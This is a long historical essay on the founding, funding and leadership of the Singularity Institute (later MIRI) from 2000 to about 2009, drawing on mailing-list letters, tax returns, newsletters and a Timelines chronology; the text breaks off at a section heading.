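# Who Built the Singularity Institute: Its Co-founders, Executives and Funders

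## The institute, its leaders and the surviving records

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity whose founders intended to build a machine more intelligent than any human and ensure that it did no harm. The "singularity" in its name is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by technology. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated the institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. It moved to California in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, but remains the same legal entity. Other people funded and ran the institute, though writers usually describe it as the creation of Yudkowsky, its best-known member.

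The founders wanted to build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humanity. A program that can rewrite its own code can in principle rewrite its own goals, so good behavior at the start proves little about how it will behave later. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice that Yudkowsky supplied in 2001, describes Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". The early institute planned to write such a program itself. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a fellow futurist, asked whether it would do research on the coming singularity or exercise a belief system. "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." His answer survives in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, a follow-up letter by his co-founder, Atkins (2000).

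The institute retreated from that plan slowly, as the statements of purpose on its tax returns show. For 2000 to 2006 the statement was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology that Issa Rice began. In 2007 the institute added fostering a research community. From 2010 it promised to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI. The 2013 statement lists four tasks, starting with research and ending with building a smarter-than-human intelligence, which the institute would do only "as necessary".

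By then MIRI was a small research institute concerned with the risks of AI. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and turn to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It was already holding workshops on logic and probability. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which extracts figures from the tax returns, lists revenue of $1.72 million and expenses of $0.70 million for 2013. Pay for executives and other staff came to about $300,000.

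Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute began. He had been writing about superhuman intelligence since 1996, and his *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out the institute's program at book length. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog on the same subject, and in 2010 he began a serial Harry Potter fan fiction that taught rationality to a wider audience. His title in 2000 was research fellow, and the chronology lists no term for him as president or executive director.

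### Who held which post

The dates below follow Timelines, whose footnotes lead to the institute's own announcements.

| Person | Post | Term | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founding directors | From July 2000 | All three were still on the board in November 2002 |
| Tyler Emerson | Executive director | 2004–2009 | Announced 4 March 2004; left early in 2009 |
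| Michael Vassar | President | 2009–2012 | Announced himself 16 February 2009; left to found MetaMed, a medical research company |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | 2011–2015 | Intern from April 2011, appointed that November; Nate Soares succeeded him |

The institute seems to have had no executive director for its first three and a half years. Yudkowsky raised the need for one in a public letter of April 2003, and Emerson arrived ten months later. Vassar's time as president later overlapped with Muehlhauser's as executive director for some months.

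These titles carry different powers. A US charity has no owner. Its board of directors holds legal authority, approves the budget, and appoints the officers and can dismiss them. Directors commonly serve without pay. An executive director is hired to run the staff and answers to the board, but need not sit on it. A president's role depends on the charity's bylaws. The president may be the chief executive or may do little more than chair meetings. A research fellow is paid to study and write, and the post gives no authority over anyone. The institute also had a board of advisors, which the investor Peter Thiel joined in February 2006. Such advisors give advice and let the charity use their names, but they have no vote.

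Yudkowsky held several of these posts. He became a fellow because several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees, as he explained in *Research Fellowship rules?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), where he asked readers what paperwork a fellowship required. He thought the arrangement would work until there was a coding project with several programmers. He was also a director from early on and remained one.

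In ProPublica's list from the 2014 tax return, the chairman, Edwin Evans, and three other directors were unpaid. Muehlhauser earned $67,000 as executive director, about two-thirds of the $103,120 paid to Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky was listed as director and secretary, so he sat on the board to which Muehlhauser answered. Vassar was one of the unpaid directors, which means he served on the board for at least part of 2014. The usual statement that he left in 2012 is correct only about the presidency, which he gave up that year.

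### Four meanings of "built"

"Built" can mean starting an institute, paying for it, managing it or doing its research. The first three can be called organizational work, which includes hiring, accounting, running events and looking after donors.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the singularity before any such institution existed. The version of the plan published in January 2000 is his alone, but three people incorporated the institute that July. Yudkowsky afterwards marked large parts of the plan obsolete.

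Two letters from November 2002 help separate the other contributions. Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer fund the institute but would stay on its board. Within a week, Yudkowsky, who continued his research, was looking for another funder. In his reply, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) said he had been working for $24,000 a year plus rent-free housing on property the Atkinses owned. He added that because he was a director as well as a fellow, he could receive only gifts that donors had specifically released to the fellowship. The institute had adopted this restriction without being legally required to, so its officers already distinguished between supporting the charity and supporting Yudkowsky.

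Several people can have a part in raising money, as with a challenge grant, in which a donor promises to match other people's gifts up to a set sum. The institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004), sought large donors who would together match up to $10,000 over 90 days, for a possible total of $20,000. Jason Joachim had pledged the first $2,000. All the money raised was to go toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. If such a drive succeeds, the matching donors, the small donors, the organizer and the person whose work attracted the gifts can each claim to have raised the money.

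Yudkowsky's writing also helped the institute find recruits and donors. The institute reported that many of its visiting fellows, young researchers it hosted from 2009, had first found it through LessWrong. It later asked donors who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and four named his Harry Potter story. Separating research strictly from organizational work would give him no credit for these recruits and gifts.

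Two historians could agree on every date and sum and still disagree about who built the institute. A founder-centered account treats it as the work of one person, in which Yudkowsky supplied the purpose and the ideas and the others helped him pursue them. A collective account also counts the people who supplied the legal body, the salary, the office and the conference as builders, since an essay proposing an institute does not create one. New evidence could not entirely settle this disagreement, because it is about which contributions ought to count. Evidence still matters, because nobody can weigh a contribution that has been forgotten. The chronology's list of things still to find out includes the question "who is Tyler Emerson?", even though he had run the institute for about five years.

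### What the records can show

The earliest evidence consists of messages to two public mailing lists on future technology, the Extropians list and SL4, where the institute met its first supporters and announced its early business. The messages are dated, and their writers signed with their titles. In an exchange from September 2000, Atkins signs as director and Yudkowsky as research fellow, which is better evidence of how they divided the work than their memories would be today. But people wrote these messages for possible supporters, and an archive of public writing gives the most prominence to those who wrote the most, since bookkeeping and telephone calls to donors leave far fewer records.

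The archives are not perfect copies either. The SL4 copy of Emerson's May 2004 bulletin contains many intelligence.org addresses, but the institute only began using that domain in 2013. The archive's software regenerated the page in July 2013, and somebody had evidently replaced the old addresses throughout. These may be the only changes, since the paragraph announcing Emerson's appointment matches word for word a passage that Timelines quotes from the institute's website.

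The best source for the institute's finances and formal posts is Form 990, the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, officers and their pay. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists returns for every year from 2000 to 2022. The early returns can lack detail. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) allowed a charity with receipts below $100,000 and assets below $250,000 to file a shorter form, which the institute did for its first year. ProPublica has extracted totals only from 2010 on, and names and pay only from 2014, so finding earlier officers requires reading the returns.

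A return is also the charity's own statement. The earliest outside report that MIRI lists is an accountant's review for 2012, and the earliest full audit is for 2016. In a review, the accountant asks questions and looks for anomalies, while an audit also involves testing the records behind the figures. MIRI lists no review or audit for the years of the Atkinses and Emerson, or for most of Vassar's presidency.

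Ranking donors by total giving can also mislead, because it favors people who gave later, when the institute was larger. MIRI's list of contributors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000 includes Thiel's foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans. It omits the Atkinses, who housed and paid the institute's only research fellow when it had few other resources. Evans is easier to trace, because he also appears in the 2004 bulletin as the giver of $7,000 and in the return for 2014 as unpaid chairman.

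Newsletters identify people whom the returns omit. Emerson's bulletin names donors of $10 a month, thanks nine volunteers, and credits Christian Rovner with eight straight weeks of progress. Newsletters are weaker evidence of results. The same bulletin, which was also an appeal for funds, describes the design for the institute's AI as "close to completion" and the institute as close enough to start forming a development team, with two members confirmed. Nine years later, the institute's statement of purpose listed building an AI last.

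Outside reviewers had less reason to flatter. Open Philanthropy (2011) contains a February 2011 exchange between the institute and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell observed that many impressive people had loose ties to the institute, such as having spoken at its conference, but that few of them endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. This is useful evidence of what the conference had and had not achieved. However, GiveWell was asking whether the institute's work was likely to help, not who deserved thanks for the past ten years.

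Recollections fill gaps in the documents, but they need the most care. The chronology's account of Amy Willey Labenz's 2009 internship, during which she uncovered a theft, comes from her own message of May 2022. She had first-hand knowledge, but she was describing her own success more than twelve years later. Memory can also fail much sooner, as when Muehlhauser, in a 2012 comment, put the theft in 2010, while the institute's 2009 return dates its discovery to November 2009.

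The chronology mixes all these materials. In its plainer version, most rows have a footnote, but the footnotes vary a good deal in strength. For example, Timelines describes Muehlhauser as "credited with significantly turning MIRI around" and cites a post by his successor, a comment by Muehlhauser himself, and a comment by a pseudonymous reader. The claim may well be true, but these sources are not enough to establish it.

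A later copy of the Timelines chronology is much less reliable. Somebody has added praise and interpretation to the rows, often in front of the old footnote, so that the new sentences look sourced. The overview includes an unfootnoted claim that Vassar further cemented the institute's role as a leader in AI safety research. The copy dates the change of name to 2012, though its own row has 30 January 2013. It also credits Yudkowsky with founding the blog Overcoming Bias, which the row for November 2006 correctly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. A history of the institute has to guard against this kind of error, which moves credit from a less famous person to a more famous one. The rows of either version are best used as leads to the letters, returns and announcements in the footnotes.

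## Brian and Sabine Atkins found and pay for the institute, 2000–2003

When Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, he had a detailed idea of an institute but was still hoping for a sponsor. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. His target date was 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, could wipe out humanity first. He doubted that a private team could work fast enough, so he planned for volunteers to write the core of the AI in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system, and for companies to build an industry around it.

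Yudkowsky argued that the project needed a nonprofit to employ full-time staff, who would speed up the work, to pay for supercomputers to run the final program, and to give supporters a place to send money, preferably with a tax deduction. He expected to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people "once we have a major sponsor". He thought grants from private foundations were the most promising source of money at first, with Silicon Valley millionaires to follow. He did not count on small donors because he believed that even charities that seek them typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors.

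The Atkinses became the sponsors within seven months, but the institute they founded with Yudkowsky differed from the one he had planned. A private research team, rather than an open project, would write the seed AI in three stages, perhaps without any AI industry to support it. Yudkowsky attributed this change largely to his own technical work, though a private team also needed a sponsor. He now thought the job might take fewer resources than he had supposed. The timing fits his explanation, since he had released a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design for a seed AI, in May 2000, two months before the founding. The Atkinses' clearest contribution was to let him work on the problem full-time without first winning a grant.

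The institute was incorporated in July 2000, but sources differ on the day. An early page of its website, quoted in Timelines, gives 27 July and names the three incorporators as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky. By 2005, 22 July was also in circulation. 27 July is the better date because it comes from the institute itself, in a passage that also names the Georgia law under which it operated. In its first tax return, at least in the line that Timelines quotes, the institute reported only the month. The state's certificate of incorporation should give the day. Perhaps the founders reached their agreement on the 22nd and the state registered it on the 27th, but that is a guess.

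The Atkinses are hard to trace, and there is no dependable account of how Brian Atkins made the money he gave to the institute. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, calls the couple "Internet entrepreneurs". The sentence names no business, and it has footnotes for the year of the founding and for Yudkowsky but none for the couple. Brian Atkins did not mention a company, a sale or a fortune in the letters discussed below.

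Even less is known about Sabine Atkins. She was an incorporator and a director, and she and Brian donated money and owned the property where Yudkowsky lived. Neither man described what she did as a director. She may have kept the accounts and dealt with the lawyers, or she may have done very little beyond giving money and voting. The letters don't show which, and they give no reason to assume that Brian did everything.

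### Brian Atkins answers the critics

Brian Atkins's part is easier to follow because he argued in public. Many members of the Extropians list already took superhuman AI seriously, but some of them doubted that a small group should try to build it. Atkins answered several of these doubters in 2000.

Atkins had settled on the outline of his case before the institute existed. In June 2000 the list was discussing Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who thought AI had more destructive potential than nuclear weapons. Atkins replied that nobody could know whether the first AI would kill everyone. He thought the useful questions were how far people could reduce the risk, how the remaining risk compared with the risk of *not* building an AI, and whom they would prefer to build the first one. On this view, even though an AI might be deadly, a careful group might do good by building the first one if somebody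 was going to build one anyway.

Critics pressed him on both halves of this argument in October. Eugene Leitl, a list member with an interest in molecular circuitry, had come to favor a temporary halt to dangerous research. He asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reconsider whether they would end up with the machine they intended, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by variation and selection rather than by direct design. Atkins answered that the institute had no plans "at this point" to use them, and that it ought to be the least of Leitl's worries, since de Garis was only waiting for faster processors. He also forwarded several pages by Ben Goertzel, another AI developer, who became the institute's director of research seven years later. Goertzel worried less about an AI turning evil than about evil people using one. None of this showed that the institute's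 own project was safe, though it may have shown that other projects were more dangerous.

James Rogers, another member, complained that most plans for releasing an AI were careless "to the point of being grossly negligent". He proposed hard limits on the AI's computing resources until people had prepared for things going wrong. He thought a limited AI would still be useful enough to raise money, which could pay for moving people off the Earth before anyone lifted the limits. Atkins dismissed the space plan as extremely unlikely within twenty years and denied that the institute planned a careless release, referring to an earlier explanation by Yudkowsky. He did not respond to the proposal to limit the AI's resources, which was the better part of Rogers's letter and did not depend on the space plan.

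Atkins's main reply to all the critics was that nobody could stop the other projects. He said there were no "Turing Police", a fictional force that keeps artificial intelligences in check, and he did not expect any. Hal Finney, a programmer, disagreed. He thought superhuman AI could easily take more than twenty years, because computer speeds might level off and AI researchers had a record of over-optimism. He expected progress to be gradual, with companies selling each improvement as it came, so the public would see the danger coming and might well demand restrictions.

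Atkins first answered that if Finney was right about the pace, Leitl had nothing to worry about, so the list should discuss what to do if Finney was wrong. This is a fair way to plan for the worst, but it doesn't address Finney's reasons for expecting slow progress. Atkins's second and stronger argument was that no government was likely to outlaw intelligent software once it had become a huge market. He added that officials couldn't allow useful research and forbid the dangerous kind without monitoring every line of code programmers typed, which strong encryption would make even harder.

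In November a friendly member, Spike Jones, observed that advocates of nanotechnology always discussed safeguards when they spoke in public. He asked what the institute's safeguards were and whether its machine would have an off switch. Atkins replied that the safety work was still "conceptual", or perhaps not even that, and that an off switch was not currently planned. The institute meant to reduce the risks before it turned the machine on. He claimed it could do so because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations of what might follow.

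This claim was too strong, since control over the first version of a self-improving program does not extend to the versions it writes later. Atkins did promise a paper on safety "relatively soon", and Yudkowsky released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* the following April. Atkins also wanted an organization that would prepare people for the risks of AI before it arrived, as the Foresight Institute did for nanotechnology. He thought this was urgent because the institute had come across a rival project, due for completion by 2003, that it thought had some chance of "waking up".

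The same letter contains the best evidence of how Atkins spent his time as a director. He told Jones that he thought about safety constantly, "And I'm not even involved in the day to day work!" There is little reason to doubt this passing remark, since it did nothing to increase his own importance. He paid for the institute, sat on its board and defended it in public, but he did not manage it.

Brian Atkins sometimes had to defend Yudkowsky's statements as well as the institute's plans. In October 2000 Yudkowsky had argued that giving ten dollars to the Extropy Institute, the group associated with the list, could save six lives. He supposed that the group would spend $1 million before the singularity and contribute 0.01 percent to a good outcome. With about six billion lives at stake, that share comes to 600,000 lives, or six for every ten dollars. Samantha Atkins, a list member (not to be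 confused with Sabine), objected that the singularity might destroy billions of lives instead. Brian replied that by "the Singularity" Yudkowsky meant a friendly one, and that discussions like theirs were making at least some AI researchers more alert to the problem. His reply clarifies what Yudkowsky meant but doesn't fix the calculation, because a gift that speeds up progress could lead to deaths if faster progress makes a bad outcome more likely.

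Atkins also had a narrow idea of what the institute was for. When Vita-More asked about its purpose in September 2000, he said that John Smart and his website, Singularity Watch, were handling the "other stuff" (spreading the idea, studying it and eventually holding conferences). The institute later spent much of its effort on these activities, though its first directors had not set it up to do them.

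### Tax exemption, Flare and the first volunteers

On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity, the US status for tax-exempt charities with broad public support. American donors could now deduct their gifts from their taxable income, a hope expressed in the January 2000 plan. He wrote that the institute was "now accepting donations", which suggests that it had not collected them from the public during its first eight months. The Atkinses seem the most likely to have paid the bills until then, although neither they nor Yudkowsky said so in these letters.

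In the version of the notice he sent to the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Five months earlier, Atkins had wished for an organization to look after the safety of AI in general, and the Singularity Institute was now taking on a little of that work.

The first piece of software on the way to a seed AI was a programming language called Flare. Before the institute existed, Yudkowsky had described Flare in the plan as one of two early components, along with the AI's architecture. The plan's first commercial promise was an AI that would help people write and debug programs, so it made sense to begin with a programmer's tool. According to Timelines, the institute formally launched the project on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin, obtained the address flare.org that December and canceled the project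 in 2003. Timelines gives neither a cost nor a reason for the cancellation. The Atkinses had stopped giving by then, but that doesn't show that Flare ended for lack of money.

The institute was slower to organize its supporters. It appointed its first volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, on 6 September 2002, more than two years after its founding. It launched a much larger website on 1 October and a mailing list for volunteers on 7 October. Michael Anissimov, who later became its advocacy director, began volunteering around this time. The institute was just starting to spread its work among more people when its main funders withdrew.

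### The money stops

Brian Atkins announced the withdrawal in early November 2002. He gave the couple's finances as the only reason and said they still thought the institute well worth helping. He added that the institute's general fund, which held other people's donations, would carry on as before, and that only Yudkowsky's fellowship would need new funding. So by 2002 the Atkinses were mainly paying for Yudkowsky to do research full-time.

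The fellowship paid $24,000 a year and came with free housing. Yudkowsky guessed that he would need about $32,000 a year to be equally well off without the housing, so it was worth roughly $8,000 a year to him. He was signing letters as a research fellow by September 2000. If the Atkinses supported him on these terms from then until October 2002, they gave about $52,000 in stipend and $17,000 in housing, or just under $70,000 altogether. This estimate is rough because the terms may have changed during those two years, and the Atkinses may also have paid for other things, such as the costs of setting up the institute.

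They were not the only large donors. Yudkowsky wrote that "one of our previous major donors", whom he did not name, had stepped in to cover four months of the fellowship, beginning in November.

In January 2000 he had thought private foundations the most promising source of money for a new institute. By November 2002 he had changed his mind. He complained that most big foundations had interests too narrow for a project like his, took many months to decide, and left the decision to committees whose members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He still considered Ashoka a good prospect, and had asked someone to consider nominating him. He also wanted to hear of small foundations whose one or two founders could decide quickly. But he thought an individual donor the most likely source. The Atkinses had been individual donors, and the institute had found no foundation to replace them.

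Yudkowsky's letter is also evidence of how much the couple's money mattered. If no new funder appeared, he planned to live on his savings until they ran low, then look for a job that left him enough energy to continue the work part-time. He would count that as failure, because the work "cannot realistically be done on a part-time basis". He was appealing for money and so had good reason to stress the need for it, but the choice he described is believable for a man without a salary. By his own account, the Atkinses had made it possible for him to work full-time.

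The Atkinses backed Yudkowsky when it was hardest to find a donor. In July 2000 he was twenty and had an outdated plan, a design for a seed AI and no institute. By 2002 a donor could look at a registered charity, a book-length account of Friendly AI and two years of work, and one came forward as soon as the couple stopped. It is reasonable to argue that other donors would have done the same as the Atkinses in 2002, but that argument is much weaker for 2000.

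The known contents of the tax returns do not establish who paid for the fellowship in each year, though the returns themselves should. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor with no connection to the institute, examined the returns for 2002 to 2009 and published his findings as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that the institute paid Yudkowsky in 2002, 2003 and 2004 through grants for work on AI. He also reported that, according to the returns, no public funds went into these grants because Yudkowsky was both an officer and the recipient.

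"Public funds" could mean government money, but the reason given suggests it means donations from the general public. If so, the statement matches the institute's voluntary rule that it could pay its fellow only from gifts released to the fellowship. Neither the statement nor Reinhart names the donors. If the grants were the fellowship under another name, the letters of November 2002 account for the money until the following February, first from the Atkinses and then from the unnamed donor, but not for the rest of 2003 or 2004. The grants continued after the Atkinses had said they could no longer give, so "no public funds" does not simply mean the couple's money.

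Reinhart's figures show that the institute was tiny but solvent, taking in more than it spent in both 2002 and 2003. It filed the short version of the return in both years, so if the income limit of 2000 still applied, it received less than $100,000 a year. At the end of 2004 it held about $32,450, roughly what Yudkowsky had estimated it would take to replace one year of his old stipend and free housing. Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001, when the couple's support probably made up a larger share of the total.

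The date the Atkinses left the board is also uncertain. In November 2002 Brian wrote that both of them would stay. ProPublica's list of directors for 2014 includes neither, and Timelines has no entry for their departure, so they left sometime in those twelve years, possibly at different times. It is also unclear whether they ever gave money again. Brian's letter shows when they stopped, but he did not rule out starting again if their finances recovered.

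With the Atkinses' money gone, Yudkowsky had to seek funding for his own salary while trying to do research. On 30 April 2003 he posted an update to SL4 about the institute's need for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality, an idea that probably grew into the Sequences. Nobody was doing the executive director's job. Rovner looked after the volunteers, and Brian Atkins had described himself as outside the daily work since 2000. The post stayed empty until Tyler Emerson took it in March 2004.

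## Tyler Emerson, the move to California and the Singularity Summit

Before joining the institute, Tyler Emerson worked with John Smart on the first Accelerating Change Conference, a yearly meeting at Stanford University about the speed of technological change. In 2000, Brian Atkins had been content to leave conferences to Smart because the institute planned to build an AI. Emerson ran the institute for about five years, moved it from Georgia to California and started its own conference, the Singularity Summit.

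The institute announced Tyler Emerson's appointment on 4 March 2004. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, dates the hiring to 11 March and calls him the second full-time employee. It is unclear who the first was. Yudkowsky worked full-time but was formally a fellow, and the same article says Christian Rovner joined as a full-time volunteer coordinator in 2002. In his first bulletin, Emerson listed his fields as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. The institute already had a researcher and wanted someone to find people and money to support him.

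### The institute in May 2004

There was not much to run. The bulletin's list of donors for March and April 2004 has nine entries.

| Donor | Gift |
|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 |
| Michael Wilson | $200 |
| Anonymous | $200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month |
| David Hansen | $100 a month |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride, Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each |

The gifts add up to $8,880 if the monthly donors each paid once in the two months, and $9,160 if they all paid twice. Either way, Evans gave more than three-quarters of the money. He and Rauhala together gave about nine-tenths, more than the 80% that Yudkowsky had expected from large donors in 2000.

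The five monthly pledges, the only predictable income on the list, came to $3,360 a year, or 14% of the $24,000 stipend that the Atkinses had been paying Yudkowsky. The bulletin does not mention Emerson's pay. An income of $9,160 in two months, most of it from one man, probably could not have supported two full-time workers for long.

This explains why the challenge grant for Yudkowsky's salary mattered so much. Emerson would not start the drive until he had all the matching money, and after Joachim's pledge he was still $8,000 short. He evidently found the rest, because the drive ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to *Yudkowsky*. He had planned for $20,000, so the matching donors must have raised their limit or other people must have given more than the match required. Within eight months of arriving, Emerson had organized a drive that raised slightly more than the $32,000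 a year Yudkowsky had said he needed.

Volunteers did much of the other work. They met in an internet chat room every Sunday evening, and Emerson credited them, especially their coordinator, Rovner, with making the progress of his first two months possible. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, became part-time advocacy director on 7 April 2004. He was to speak at conferences and write for a wider public.

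Some supporters gave both money and time. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, is on the donor list for $200. On 1 June the institute announced him as an associate researcher, its second official researcher after Yudkowsky. He may have been the second member of the AI development team, whom Emerson had mentioned two weeks earlier without naming. Michael Roy Ames, one of the nine volunteers Emerson thanked by name, set up a Canadian branch in 2004 so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief. The Canada Revenue Agency recognized the branch as a charity, but neither the 2005 copy of the Wikipedia article nor the later one, *Singularity Institute*, gives its income.

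Emerson's first campaign, "3 Laws Unsafe", made use of the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, due on 16 July 2004. The film took its name from a book by Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey three laws: do not harm humans, follow human orders and protect yourself, with the earlier laws overriding the later ones. Asimov often wrote about how these laws fail. The institute wanted a website that would continue his criticism and persuade filmgoers that a few such rules would not make an AI moral. In mid-May Emerson was still asking for designers, writers and people who could improve the site's search ranking.

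The institute opened AsimovLaws.com on 14 July, two days before the film, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it. *Yudkowsky* calls the campaign a success, in a passage that reads like the institute's own publicity. It doesn't give the number of visitors, and there is no sign of how many became donors or volunteers. The campaign does show that the institute could now finish a public project by a chosen date.

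### To the Bay Area

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005, according to Timelines. The move seems to have mainly involved two people, Emerson, who went to Sunnyvale, and Yudkowsky, who went to Santa Clara. Anissimov moved to Santa Clara that August and began working for the institute full-time. Two years later, the institute's postal address was a box in Palo Alto. The 2005 Wikipedia article attributes the move to the dozens of donors and supporters who already lived in the area.

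The institute's finances improved in the same year. According to Reinhart's reading of the tax returns in *SIAI*, it reported starting 2006 with $95,105, about three times what it had held at the end of 2004. It also filed the full return for 2005, after filing the short one for the previous three years. By Reinhart's arithmetic, however, the 2006 opening balance should have been $70,179 higher. He concluded that the institute had left program costs out of part of its 2005 return, and that no money was missing. From 2006 it reported paying its main officers salaries, whereas it had earlier paid Yudkowsky through grants.

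Emerson's institute also recruited better-known people as advisors. In October 2004 it set up an advisory board with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had written popular books about the future of AI, and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on aging, joined later that year. Three of the four spoke at the first Summit.

### The first Summit, at Stanford

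Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release for the Singularity Summit to the SL4 mailing list a month before the event, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The summit was a free one-day conference in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds, language and computers, hosted it. The institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Peter Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a design studio, a biotechnology company and a student club.

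Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Thiel and Emerson moderated. The other speakers included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who was to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D image. *Singularity Institute* puts the attendance at 1,300.

*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, described the institute as the main force behind the Summit. The blogger wrote that the institute had changed from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group since Emerson "took the reins", and cited Thiel's support as the high point. Emerson replied that the description of the Summit was only partly accurate, because Stanford's program was organizing it and the institute was a co-sponsor. He also did not want sole credit for Thiel's support, saying Thiel had been very impressed by the institute's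 aims and especially by Yudkowsky's work.

Emerson had no obvious reason to play down his own part, so his correction deserves weight. But the institute contributed more than its name. The press release lists Emerson first among the contacts for journalists and gives his telephone number for public inquiries. Todd Davies, the program's associate director, was the contact at Stanford. The fundraising drive that Thiel had matched that winter was also partly meant to pay for the Summit. Most likely, Stanford provided the hall and academic standing, and Emerson did a large share of the organizing.

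In the comments under the same post, Emerson had to defend the institute, as Atkins had six years earlier. A reader named Kip thought its members were too confident that the singularity would turn out well. Emerson replied that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and would build it only if research showed that it was. This was much more cautious than Yudkowsky's statement of the institute's purpose in 2000. Kip then quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

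Kip's better question was why people who feared a disaster did not try to delay it. Emerson answered, much as Atkins had, that somebody would probably build a self-improving AI someday. This is a reason to study safety, but it does not explain why delay would be useless, since delay would allow more time for that study.

Three days before the Summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes, a writer on technology and politics, as a speaker. Hughes spoke at the second Summit, though there is no evidence that the complaint influenced this.

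### Tickets, costs and attendance

*The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) advertised two days of talks by seventeen speakers, with Thiel as master of ceremonies. The institute now organized the summit, and Emerson chaired it. He said in the press release that discussion of advanced AI had to spread beyond a small group of scientists, "which is why I have created the summit". His claim to have created it is compatible with his 2006 remarks if he started the series and Stanford hosted the first summit.

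Tickets cost $50 and included two lunches and a reception. Reinhart reports in *SIAI* that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge and to accept sponsors, but it began charging in 2007 and had sponsors as early as 2006. Reinhart himself found in the returns that the institute first received income from the Summit in 2007, which agrees with the press release.

The institute reported a cost of $101,577 for the 2007 Summit, split across several parts of its tax return. That was more than three times all the money it held at the end of 2004. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine, Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600. Even if everyone had paid the $50 ticket price, sales would have come to about $30,000, leaving more than $70,000 for sponsors and donors to cover. The price was deliberately low.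 Emerson wrote that such events normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he wanted a large audience.

The dates and cities below follow Timelines, with venues from *Singularity Institute* where it gives them.

| Summit | Place | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Emerson, with Todd Davies's program as host |
| 8–9 September 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | Emerson, as chair |
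| 25 October 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | Emerson, with a group of volunteers |
| 3–4 October 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York | Unclear; Michael Vassar gave the introduction |
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | Amy Willey Labenz, executive producer |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Labenz |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Labenz |

The volunteers who helped Emerson run the 2008 Summit included Bruce Klein, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Jonas Lamis and Gyale Young. The press release *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* names Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel, in that order, as the Summit's founders and the institute as its host.

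Emerson left early in 2009. Timelines gives no reason, and later statements about the Summit's founding leave him out. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute's page about the conference, names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders. Both men had good claims to be included. The page lists a talk or discussion by Kurzweil for each of the seven years, and Thiel gave money, moderated and spoke. But the press releases of 2006 and 2007 connect Emerson with the arrangements and give neither Kurzweil nor Thiel an organizing job.

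### Labenz and the surplus

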